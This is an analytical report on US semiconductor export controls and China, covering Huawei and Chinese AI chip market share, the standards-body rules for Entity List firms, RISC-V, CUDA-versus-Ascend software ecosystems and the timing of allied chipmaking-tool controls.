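By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back almost as much as its shortage of memory. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, which is 12 to 18 percent of its forecast for Nvidia's output in 2028. These later figures are rough, because the forecasts for 2025 missed by a wide margin.

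### The Chinese share of the market

Chinese companies now supply most of the AI chips sold in China, though estimates of their share differ.

| Research firm | Measure | Year | Chinese share | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | AI cards shipped | 2025 | 41% | 59% |
| TrendForce | AI server market | 2025 | 66% | 34% |
| TrendForce | AI server market | 2026, forecast | 79% | 21% |
| Bernstein | AI chip market | 2026, forecast | about 80% | about 20% |

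The TrendForce figures, from Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, include chips that Chinese internet companies design for their own use, which account for 23 percent of the market in 2026. In the Bernstein forecast, from TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), Huawei has about half the market and Nvidia has 8 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since said that the company's share has dropped to zero.

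A high domestic market share is poor evidence of a strong domestic industry when the main foreign seller cannot sell. In IDC's count for 2025, Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million cards, Nvidia about 2.2 million and AMD about 160,000. Without Nvidia's cards, the Chinese share would have been 91 percent instead of 41, with no increase in Chinese output. The figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and probably most smuggled chips.

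Both Washington and Beijing pushed Nvidia out of China. Beijing has pressed Chinese companies to replace Nvidia's products and blocked imports of the H20 after the Trump administration had approved them. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. Whatever the motive, a government that blocks legal imports could protect its chipmakers without American export controls.

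### Would China have done this anyway?

China's plans for self-sufficiency are older than the chip controls. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, set ambitious targets for domestic chips. A leaked directive known as Document 79 circulated in the weeks before the October 2022 rules and encouraged companies to buy Chinese technology even when foreign products were better. Huawei and the memory maker YMTC were already working on advanced packaging in 2022, too early for those rules to have been the original reason for the work.

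But Whitney and colleagues note that Chinese chip companies kept relying on foreign suppliers for years after Beijing set its targets. They began to change after American restrictions nearly bankrupted the telecommunications company ZTE in 2018 and the United States listed Huawei the following year. CSIS concludes in *Designing Out U.S. Technology* that the 2022 controls did not change China's policy but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts. That seems the most plausible reading, though CSIS does not estimate how large the acceleration was.

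A stronger objection to the critics is that, although a control on finished chips gives Huawei more customers, controls on tools and memory limit how many it can serve. The Ascend 910C had sold out by August 2026, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). As with Nvidia, extra customers add little to Huawei's sales while it can sell every chip it makes. They would matter more if Chinese factories got enough memory to meet the demand.

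Chinese AI developers also describe a shortage. DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper, McGuire reports. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI. Immature software was part of the problem. This is good evidence that the controls have held back Chinese AI development, but it does not refute the claim that they speed up China's chip industry. The shortage also gives other Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei and help it fix its products.

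McGuire calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. In deciding whether to withhold the chips, Washington therefore has to weigh denying Chinese developers that power now against leaving Huawei with less competition while it improves.

Neither side can observe what would have happened without the controls. If Huawei had kept its access to TSMC and South Korean memory, it would probably have kept using them, since it went to great lengths to get both for the 910C. Its AI chips might then be better and more plentiful. SMIC and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would have had fewer guaranteed customers and might be further behind. The controls could have slowed Chinese chip design and AI development while speeding up Chinese manufacturing, so critics who point to the growth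 of Chinese factories and defenders who point to Nvidia's lead could both be right.

Recent events do not isolate the effect of controls either. Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. The December 2024 control increased demand for CXMT's HBM because some customers could no longer legally buy it from South Korea. But the worldwide shortage raised prices, and Beijing wanted a domestic supplier, so CXMT might have expanded even without the control.

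## How do export controls disrupt the bodies that write technical standards?

BIS listed Huawei in 2019 to restrict its supplies, but the listing also limited what American engineers could say to Huawei's engineers on the committees that write technical standards. BIS took five years and three rules to remove most of that limit.

### How a standards body works

A phone can connect to a mast built by another company because both makers followed the same written specification. Some standards arise because one company's product dominates a market, as Nvidia's software does in AI. Many others come from voluntary bodies that any interested company can usually join. Members' engineers submit proposals, argue over test results and revise the draft until most members accept it, and the body then publishes it. Nobody has to adopt the standard, although governments sometimes write one into law. The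 work continues after publication, for instance at "plugfests", where rivals connect their unreleased products to find out why they fail to work together.

Competitors share information at these meetings because each wants the standard to suit its own technology. A company that can show its method works has a better chance of getting it adopted. If the method is adopted, the company avoids a redesign and can collect royalties on any patents it holds that everyone must use to comply. In 2022 Huawei held more such patents for 5G than any other firm, and Chinese firms together held a third of them, according to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*.

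A standard specifies what a product must do, and each company decides how to build it. ITIF's *The US-China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024) gives the example of Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon, which followed nearly identical specifications but had very different internal designs. Companies compete on those designs and have little reason to reveal them to a standards committee.

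Talking to a standards committee can count as exporting, because American rules control "technology", including know-how shared in conversation. The rules exempt published information, but a draft standard is not yet published. *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*, from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, points out that engineers exchange ideas long before publication and that some of those ideas never reach the final text. An American who explains a test result may therefore be exporting it to every foreign company in the room. The speaker may not know which companies those are, since BIS's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024) notes that participants' employers are generally not known.

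### Huawei and the three standards rules

On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List. The listing required a licence even for low-level information that a company could send to most other Chinese firms without one. Huawei stayed in the standards bodies, so American members had to decide what they could still discuss with Huawei present.

Six days later BIS issued a temporary licence that allowed, among other things, work needed to develop 5G standards in a recognised body, but did not mention other standards. BIS removed the 5G clause in August 2019, after deciding that existing rules already allowed the work, and posted an opinion on how the exemption for published information applied. It withdrew that opinion ten months later, when it issued the first of three rules written specifically for standards.

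| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the information | Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates | Organisations listed under the Entity List's main provision | Any participant |
| What companies may share | Low-level technology | Low-level technology and software, and some encryption | The same |
| Which work qualifies | Writing or revising a standard in a body that fits a government definition | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard that members intend to publish | The same, plus work on published and mandatory standards |

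"Low-level" here means items that do not appear on the control list, or that appear there only for anti-terrorism reasons.

BIS's *Release of “Technology” to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let Americans discuss a draft standard with Huawei but not with any other listed company, so an engineer could still break the law if a smaller listed company was part of the same discussion. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020), which represents American chipmakers, told BIS that the Entity List had "particularly affected" its members because so many of them worked in standards bodies. BIS received 22 relevant comments, 18 of them from associations and industry organisations. All the commenters broadly supported the rule, but most said it had not removed their uncertainty.

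BIS tried again with *Authorization of Certain “Items” to Entities on the Entity List* (2022). This rule defined the work it covered instead of the body doing it, so companies no longer had to establish whether each body qualified. It lifted only the licence requirement that came from the Entity List's main provision, although BIS described it as applying to the whole list. Between the first rule and 2024, BIS added more than 400 organisations to the list under other provisions. The 2022 rule also left in place the separate controls on military end users and on Russia and Belarus.

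American companies therefore still had to check who belonged to each body and which rule applied to them. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed organisation might attend. Others complained that the exemption seemed to stop when a standard was published, which is when most testing of finished products begins. The exemption also excluded mandatory standards, which created a problem for aviation because American and Russian agencies both work in the International Civil Aviation Organization and countries turn its standards into law.

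Under the simpler July 2024 rule, the export regulations do not apply to information that is low-level or falls within the encryption provision, if members share it to work on a standard that they have published or intend to publish. An American engineer can tell a committee how a draft radio protocol performed in ordinary tests, whoever is present. If the engineer also describes how to manufacture an advanced AI chip, the exemption does not cover that description, and the engineer may need a licence.

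Companies must still classify information before they share it. A group called TTRA objected to this requirement in comments reported by the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2024). It argued that sharing information in public standards work is hardly different from presenting it at an open conference, which the rules already treat as publication. The comparison is fair for an open committee whose papers anyone can obtain, but weaker for a plugfest, where two companies may exchange confidential details that never become public.

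The rule has changed little since. In October 2024 BIS added some spacecraft software and technology to the exemption (BIS, *Patents and standards-related activity*). If BIS revives the suspended Affiliates Rule, part of the old difficulty could return. Low-level standards work would stay exempt, but anyone sharing more sensitive information would have to investigate the owners of every company present, because the Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of all listed firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

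### What BIS concluded about its own controls

By 2024 BIS accepted that its controls had done harm. It wrote that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, which had begun to see the United States as "a less than ideal place" for meetings. It judged that losing American participation was a far greater risk than releasing low-level technology to listed firms.

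BIS had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage from its own rules, which makes this account more credible. But BIS seems to have relied heavily on companies and standards organisations that wanted a wider exemption, and it received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule. It did not report how many meetings Americans missed or how many proposals they withheld.

The reasoning is persuasive even without those numbers, because an American export control cannot remove Huawei from an international committee and so mainly restricts the Americans on it. Most of the information at stake was also of a kind that other Chinese companies could already receive. One commenter warned that listed companies shut out of a standards body might not share the security flaws they discovered.

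### RISC-V and the move to Switzerland

The dispute over RISC-V concerns a standard that is already public. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of commands that software can give a processor. Most laptops and servers use Intel and AMD's x86 instruction set and most phones use Arm's. Both are proprietary, but anyone may build a RISC-V processor without paying a royalty. Krste Asanović and his students at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010. Its base contains 47 instructions, and designers can add others for particular uses. Nvidia, Google, Qualcomm and China's Alibaba all use it.

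In 2020 the non-profit that maintains RISC-V moved its incorporation from the United States to Switzerland, a decision that CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* dates to late 2019. According to ITIF, the organisation worried that it might breach American sanctions because Huawei and other Chinese firms were members. In *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry*, Feng's 2026 report for the American broadcaster NPR, Asanović said the move was meant to show neutrality, because India, Europe and Japan, as well as China, feared American control of the technology.

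The argument in Washington continued after the move. In November 2023 members of the House committee on competition with China asked the Commerce Department to use export controls to keep American companies out of RISC-V. The department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the security implications.

#### The case for restriction

The best argument for restriction is that each Chinese company that adopts RISC-V reduces Washington's future leverage, even if no secrets leak at meetings. Governments can stop Intel or Arm from licensing designs to Chinese firms, but nobody can withdraw a licence for RISC-V. ITIF opposes restrictions but agrees that China backs RISC-V because it wants to depend less on products and standards that American sanctions could cut off.

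Working with Americans also saves Chinese companies effort. A new instruction set is of little use until programmers have written compilers and other software for it. A project launched in 2023 to write this software for RISC-V included Google, Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm alongside Alibaba's chip unit. Serge Leef, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought RISC-V might let China "save 20 years of engineering". That estimate is probably too high, because a company still has to design and manufacture a competitive chip. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who opposes a ban, told Feng that RISC-V helps Chinese companies innovate faster, though it does not give them a finished design.

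#### The objections

Asanović mainly objects that Washington cannot effectively control a specification that anyone can download. American rules exempt published information, and the organisation that publishes RISC-V is Swiss. But this objection does not fully answer the proposal in Congress to stop American companies from taking part in RISC-V. Such a ban could deprive Chinese firms of future American contributions, even though they would keep the present specification.

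Those firms could probably carry on without the Americans. In 2025, 12 of the organisation's 24 premier members were based in China and nine in the United States. ITIF expects a ban to split RISC-V into an American version and one for everyone else. American chipmakers would then have to design for both, while software companies would write first for the larger market. Asanović thinks China could also create its own open instruction set. These forecasts are untested, but the proposal has a real weakness, since a ban would immediately remove American influence over RISC-V and might slow Chinese companies only a little.

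Washington can also restrict products without restricting the standard. The limits on AI chips apply whether or not a chip uses RISC-V, and ITIF notes that manufacturing controls also cover RISC-V chips. It adds that American industry experts think Chinese RISC-V processors do not perform especially well, and that even a good Chinese design would fall behind without the best foundries. These controls do not refute the leverage argument, however, because they will matter less if Chinese factories catch up.

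#### RISC-V in 2026

American companies were still taking part in RISC-V in 2026, and the standard was closer to use in data centres. TMTPost's *一步一个脚印，RISC-V落地生根*, a Chinese industry analysis from August, reports that version 1.0 of a common specification for RISC-V servers had been released and says this removed the main standards obstacle to that market. Products may take much longer. CSIS estimated in 2025 that RISC-V would need at least ten years to compete with x86 and Arm in mainstream consumer electronics. Wu Wei, who leads a RISC-V group in Beijing, told Feng that many Chinese companies in the field are immature and disappear when their funding runs out.

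RISC-V International has not left the United States in any practical sense. Its *And the 2026 RISC-V Advocate of the Year Is* (2026) advertises the next North American summit, in San Francisco in February 2027.

### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s an American export control changed the content of a standard. The government generally let companies export only weakened encryption, so SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic, offered "export-grade" options beside the strong ones. Some of the export options used 40-bit secret keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2^40) such keys, and a computer that tested a billion a second could try them all in about 18 minutes. The export options also set a 512-bit limit on some of the keys that a browser and server used to agree on a secret.

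The US government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but many servers kept the old options so that they could still work with old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these options. An attacker who could intercept a connection altered its opening messages so that the server used an export-grade key, then broke that key and read the traffic. The attacks worked even when the browser and the server both supported strong encryption, and even inside the United States, where the export limits had never applied.

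The engineers of the 1990s avoided creating two incompatible protocols by including both strong and weak encryption in one. The weakness affected everyone who used the protocol and remained for 15 years after the control ended. The Huawei rules did not weaken any standard in this way, but they raise a similar problem of timing. The exemption BIS made for standards work in 2024 did not reopen decisions that committees had made while American members were holding back.

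### How much has actually split?

A standard has split when companies build products to two incompatible specifications for the same job. Most of the evidence that export controls cause such splits is prediction. Four commenters on the 2022 rule warned that controls would cut off American standards work from the rest of the world, and BIS agreed that fragmentation could follow. ITIF says American sanctions have already fractured one standard, for the energy efficiency of servers and data centres, but mentions it only briefly.

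RISC-V has so far grown without splitting. Its organisation went from 236 members in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025. In October 2024 it approved RVA23, a standard set of extensions that gives programmers a common target across different companies' chips. RISC-V could still split from within, because any company may add private instructions. Nine Chinese chip designers formed their own RISC-V patent alliance in 2023, though sharing patents does not by itself create a separate standard.

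The evidence that Americans took less part is stronger, though nobody seems to have measured how much less. A good test would compare American proposals and attendance before and after May 2019, in bodies with listed members and in similar bodies without them. Lower participation can be expensive even if no standard splits. Companies from other countries may write the shared specification around their own patents and products, and American firms would then have to redesign their products or pay royalties to sell them.

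## Do chip hardware and software split into rival systems?

An AI chip also depends on de facto standards, such as Nvidia's software. China is now building its own versions of most of them. The Chinese and American versions differ most in low-level software and in the links between chips, and much less in the code that AI developers write every day.

### How CUDA became a standard

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, a free framework in which one line of code can multiply two large matrices. PyTorch runs that line by calling a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. The kernel cuts the matrices into blocks, moves them into fast memory and divides the arithmetic among thousands of parallel threads. If the job runs on many chips, a communication library moves the results between them.

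The Chinese commentary *老黄最担心的事还是发生了？* (凤凰网, 2026) estimates that ordinary code may get half of a chip's performance, while a highly tuned kernel can get more than 80 percent. Nvidia has spent almost twenty years building tuned kernels and programming tools into CUDA. As a result, researchers publish new methods with code for Nvidia chips, students learn CUDA, and employers can hire people who know it, all of which gives the next developer more reason to choose Nvidia.

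A company that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite kernels, retrain engineers and check that its models still give the same results. When the food-delivery company Meituan moved its AI training to Chinese chips, it wrote many basic operations itself that Nvidia's software usually supplies, according to 凤凰网's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, needed even more help, with more than 1,000 engineers working on its move to Huawei's chips at the peak.

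### When a switch pays

Suppose a company needs a fixed amount of computing for three years. This costs $30 million a year on Nvidia chips and $34 million a year on a Chinese platform. Moving the company's software in either direction costs $20 million.

| Situation | Cost with Nvidia | Cost with the Chinese platform | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company uses Nvidia, with no control | 3 × 30 = $90 million | 3 × 34 + 20 = $122 million | Stay with Nvidia |
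| Control leaves only a weaker Nvidia chip, at $45 million a year | 3 × 45 = $135 million | 3 × 34 + 20 = $122 million | Switch |
| Government lifts the control after the switch | 3 × 30 + 20 = $110 million | 3 × 34 = $102 million | Stay with the Chinese platform |

In the last row, Nvidia is $4 million a year cheaper, as it was at the start. But three years of savings total $12 million, less than the $20 million cost of switching back. The company would return only if Nvidia were more than about $6.7 million a year cheaper, and it would require an even larger saving if it feared another control.

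If moving the software cost $10 million, the company would still switch under the control, but it would switch back once the control ended, because returning would cost $100 million and staying would cost $102 million. Lower switching costs make a split easier to start and to reverse.

### CANN against CUDA

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA and runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei also offers MindSpore, a framework that can replace PyTorch. Kernels written for CUDA do not run on CANN, partly because the two companies' chips organise parallel work differently.

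*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from a research institute in Shenzhen, shows how much the software matters. The institute's engineers gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, further training on Ascend 910C chips. With the available open-source recipe, only 11.67 percent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity went into useful work. After the engineers reorganised the job and rewrote the slowest kernels, the figure rose to 34.22 percent, so the same chips did 2.93 times as much work. A buyer without such engineers would have needed almost three times as many chips to match that. The report includes no run of the same job on Nvidia chips, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two platforms.

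DeepSeek has begun to supply some of the missing software. In September 2026 it released computing and communication libraries for Ascend, developed with Huawei, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). The release is part of a wider effort around the programming language TileLang. A programmer describes a calculation and how to divide the data, and a compiler produces the code for a particular chip. TileLang already supports Nvidia, AMD and Apple chips, and has a version for Ascend.

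In December DeepSeek also released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for customers on Ascend chips. Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that, until then, developers had tuned most such software for CUDA and left Chinese chipmakers to adapt it. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, DeepInfer typically began its answer in 277 milliseconds and produced 138 tokens per second, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times. That is fast enough for a commercial service, though the article gives no Nvidia figure for comparison.

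#### How much PyTorch helps

PyTorch hides much of the difference between chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a model that reads and generates images, was trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. An add-on redirected PyTorch's CUDA calls to Huawei's software, so the developers did not have to rewrite those calls in the model's files. But they did have to rebuild one important kernel, which handled the model's "experts", the groups of weights that the model uses selectively. They also planned the training around each chip's limited memory.

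A new model with an unusual design is therefore harder to move to a different chip than a familiar one. In the DeepSeek-V4-Pro work, the model's own attention method, which selects the parts of a long text that matter, took about a quarter of the computing time. The kernels for this method spent most of that time moving data.

AI may reduce this cost. The Shenzhen team used an AI agent to tune kernels, and *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes using AI to develop training software for both Nvidia's H100 and Ascend. The Ascend versions trained models of only 130 million and 1 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

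### Which Chinese models use Chinese chips?

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then refine it, and finally run it for users. Pretraining takes the most computing power and is the hardest stage to move. As late as mid-June 2026, Chinese chips were common for running models but no top Chinese model was known to have used them for pretraining, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

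Two weeks later Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan did not name the chips it used for training, but Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, notes that it used Huawei's communication library, and 凤凰网 reports that the chips were Huawei's Ascend.

| Model | Developer | Chips used for training |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | About 50,000 Ascend chips, reportedly |
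| Xing 4, 285-billion-parameter version | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C |
| TeleChat3 | China Telecom | Ascend |
| Spark | iFlytek | Ascend |
| Ernie 5.1 | Baidu | Baidu's own Kunlun chips |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Chinese chips, make not named |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Nvidia, reportedly; also runs on Ascend |

Meituan's claim that LongCat-2.0 was the first trillion-parameter model trained on Chinese chips is doubtful, because China Telecom's *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) had described models of that size on Ascend chips six months earlier. Meituan makes a more impressive claim on its page for *LongCat-2.0*, that it pretrained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens without ever having to return to an earlier saved version.

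Meituan needed a great many chips to do this. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, gives its throughput as more than 1 trillion tokens a day on 50,000 chips, with about 48 billion parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, trained on Nvidia's H800, processed 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters in 2.8 million chip-hours. A rough measure of the work done is tokens multiplied by active parameters, divided by chip-hours:

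- LongCat-2.0: 1 trillion × 48 billion ÷ 1.2 million ≈ 4 × 10^16
- DeepSeek-V3: 14.8 trillion × 37 billion ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 20 × 10^16

Each H800 did about five times as much work per hour. The comparison is crude, because the figure for Meituan's throughput is a minimum and long inputs add work that the formula leaves out. The gap also reflects both weaker chips and less mature software. Still, the comparison suggests that a Chinese company can now train a very large model on Chinese chips if it can get enough of them.

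China Telecom went further and changed the shape of its model to suit the chip. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) explains that the Ascend 910C is strong at multiplying matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at reading memory. The engineers therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training throughput by about 10 percent. They also used MindSpore instead of PyTorch, so in this case the split extends to the software framework.

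DeepSeek, whose models are among China's best, may be the next to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It plans to use them for V5, according to a Chinese press report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An earlier attempt to train a DeepSeek model on Ascend failed, so the plan is weak evidence of a split until the model exists.

### Links between chips

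The AI chips in a rack need much faster links than an ordinary network provides. Nvidia's link, NVLink, is proprietary. Nvidia's American rivals support UALink, which SemiAnalysis' *UALink* describes as an open standard meant to let other companies build racks that work like one giant chip. AMD is adopting it for its Helios racks. The UALink group had published its first specification by mid-2025, but Broadcom published a competing one based on Ethernet, according to APNIC (2025). ABI Research's *UALink versus NVLink* judged UALink years behind NVLink.

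Huawei's alternative is UnifiedBus, which it uses to join Ascend chips into what it calls supernodes. One supernode, CloudMatrix384, connects 384 Ascend chips and 192 general-purpose processors, according to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei wants a single protocol to replace NVLink, the PCIe connections inside servers and the TCP/IP protocols of ordinary networks.

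Huawei claims in an announcement that UnifiedBus raises bandwidth from hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes per second and cuts the round-trip time between chips from 7 microseconds to 2 (财经网, *以灵衢互联为核心，打造集群与超节点协同的新计算架构*, 2026). Nvidia's B300 has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, so the claimed bandwidth is in the same range.

The Shenzhen team's measurements partly support this. Communication took 52 percent of the chips' working time before tuning, but the constant traffic between the model's experts took less than 8 percent. The team attributes that low share to the fast links.

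A chip built for UnifiedBus cannot connect to an NVLink rack. This incompatibility matters less than it would for phones, because customers usually buy a rack as a unit and move models and data between racks over ordinary networks. It mainly affects companies that make switches, processors and memory, because they may have to design for several systems.

Huawei opened the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification to partners in September 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Huawei's open-source gambit*. But Huawei still controls it, and TechRadar questions its governance and its long-term compatibility with other companies' products. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to accept those risks, but they do not explain why American companies also have three competing systems.

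### Chiplets and number formats

A chiplet is a small die that a manufacturer joins to others in one package. Intel, AMD, Arm, TSMC and other companies launched UCIe in 2022 to specify how chiplets from different makers exchange data. Alibaba soon joined its board. A Chinese industry group published its own chiplet interface standard in December 2022.

There is little evidence of a split here. Neither standard's use in China's leading AI chips is well documented, and no good public source compares how the two perform in such chips. Huawei designs the main dies in its Ascend packages itself, so it can join them with a private link. A common standard would matter more if Chinese companies began to buy one another's chiplets.

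Number formats have attracted more attention. In August 2025 DeepSeek said it had chosen a format called UE8M0 for the next generation of Chinese chips. The format comes from an open 2023 specification that Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft helped write, although the announcement sounded like a break with Nvidia. In that specification, a block of 32 low-precision numbers shares one scale, which UE8M0 stores as a power of two. If the scale is 1/8, a stored value of 1.5 represents 0.1875. Nvidia's recent chips also support the format, so DeepSeek's choice made its model easier to run on Chinese chips without tying it to them.

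Huawei's HiF8 format differs from the shared formats in that it divides its eight bits differently depending on the size of the number. This gives more precision to values near 1 and extends the range of very large and very small values it can represent. Huawei's engineers published simulations of HiF8 in 2024, and the Ascend 950 supports it alongside the shared formats. A developer can convert a model from HiF8 to run on another chip but has to test its accuracy again.

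### Chip design software

In principle, chip designers can move between American and Chinese software more easily than kernel programmers can, because the industry has common file formats for circuits and layouts. Foundries make switching harder. A foundry gives designers a kit of files describing how its transistors behave, and it prepares and tests that kit for particular software. A new supplier such as China's Empyrean therefore needs a foundry's help before customers will trust its tools. Chinese foundries have good reason to help, particularly after BIS briefly required licences for American design software in 2025.

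Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above. These tools did not cover the most advanced chips, which are the hardest to design. A paper on design software in the same CSIS series as Whitney and colleagues' report found that American companies still dominated the market but were slowly losing share. It described staff shortages and weak enforcement as greater threats to American economic security than Chinese substitution. This judgment is more credible because the paper's funders included a trade group for design software companies, which might have preferred a stronger warning about lost sales.

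### Does selling chips keep Chinese developers dependent?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American companies should sell chips to China so that its developers keep building on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a similar argument in July 2025. In the example above, sales would keep a company in the first row of the table, where it has no reason to pay to switch. Its engineers would continue writing CUDA code, and Huawei would have fewer skilled users to improve CANN.

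DeepSeek's history fits this argument. It reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia chips, and 凤凰网 suggests that it did so to save time and use the software it already had. DeepSeek published its main Ascend tools only after Nvidia had lost its legal sales in China. But by then Huawei was also about to offer better chips, so the timing does not show that Nvidia's loss of sales led DeepSeek to publish the tools.

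Meituan's history is harder to reconcile with the argument that selling chips to a country keeps its buyers dependent. Meituan began working with Chinese chips in 2023, although Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China for most of that year. It wanted a secure supply, according to 凤凰网, and had long been close to Huawei. Nvidia's sales did not keep Meituan dependent because it already feared losing access to the chips. The dependence argument is therefore stronger for a country that has never faced export controls than for one on which Washington has imposed several.

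Critics reply that Beijing will promote Chinese systems whatever Washington allows companies to sell. Beijing's decision to block the H20 supports this view, since Chinese customers won't come to depend on a chip they cannot import. State-owned companies such as China Telecom may also choose Ascend chips for reasons other than cost. But official pressure has limits. DeepSeek reportedly still trained its flagship model on Nvidia chips this year.

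The critics also argue that PyTorch makes switching easy, so selling chips earns little loyalty. This is partly right, as *Intern Lumina U2* shows, but it also weakens the fear of a permanent split, because a company that can easily leave Nvidia can easily come back.

Dependence is also hard to use as leverage, because Washington must be able to threaten to cut off supply, and each threat gives buyers another reason to leave. Renewed sales would probably slow the move to Huawei among companies that are free to choose, mainly because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. But sales are unlikely to stop the move now that several companies have paid to switch and DeepSeek has published much of the software others need.

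### Who pays for two systems?

Chinese developers have so far needed the most extra engineering time and chips because of the split. They also face more than two systems, because Chinese chipmakers do not share a single replacement for CUDA. More than ten chipmakers separately adapted their software for a SenseTime model released in November 2026, according to *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 had support from both Huawei and Alibaba at release, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Shared software is reducing the duplication. FlagOS, from a Beijing research institute, connects 35 chips from 21 companies, and Chi and Xu report that it can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day.

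Nvidia and its customers lose some free engineering work. In early 2025 DeepSeek published fast kernels that anyone could use on Nvidia chips, and it now does similar work for Ascend chips.

Buyers in other countries could gain a second supplier. Huawei began offering computing power from the Ascend 950 to overseas customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). That was less than two weeks after BIS added licence requirements for Nvidia chips going to five countries. But these buyers may have to choose between American and Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because the chips were probably designed or made with American technology.

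The cost of switching hardware depends on how a buyer uses the chips. Foreign developers already use LongCat-2.0 over the internet, and their code stays the same whatever hardware runs the model. A Malaysian company that trained its own model on rented Ascend chips would have to pay to adapt its software to them, and perhaps pay again to move to other chips.

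## How do supply chains split, and what does the split cost?

The average chip factory contains about 1,200 machines from many suppliers. Its owner can replace American machines with Japanese, Dutch or Chinese ones, one type at a time, and keep producing chips. The supply chain for chipmaking tools can therefore split over years of separate purchases.

### The months between American and allied rules

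In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before its allies had agreed to do the same. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to follow, in a deal that CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* examines. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, though ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of the year. So Chinese factories had about nine months to buy freely from Japan, and more than a year to take delivery of most Dutch machines.

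China provided 14 percent of ASML's revenue in 2022 and 26 percent in 2023, according to the company's annual accounts. The share kept rising after the Dutch rules took effect, reaching 36 percent in 2024, a figure that also appears in Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that ASML sold most of its immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type after extreme ultraviolet, to China that year.

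David and Stewart (2024), in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, link the growth in China's 2023 tool imports to new factories for older kinds of chips. Chinese buyers were also stockpiling in case of further controls. They bought more from American companies too, so they were not only replacing American suppliers.

### Where allied rules still differ

In late 2024, a second CSIS report by Whitney and colleagues compared US, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chipmaking tools. Japan and the Netherlands had no close equivalent of the US Entity List, and their companies could keep engineers inside Chinese factories to install and repair machines. South Korea, Israel and Germany, which also make tools, had not adopted similar controls.

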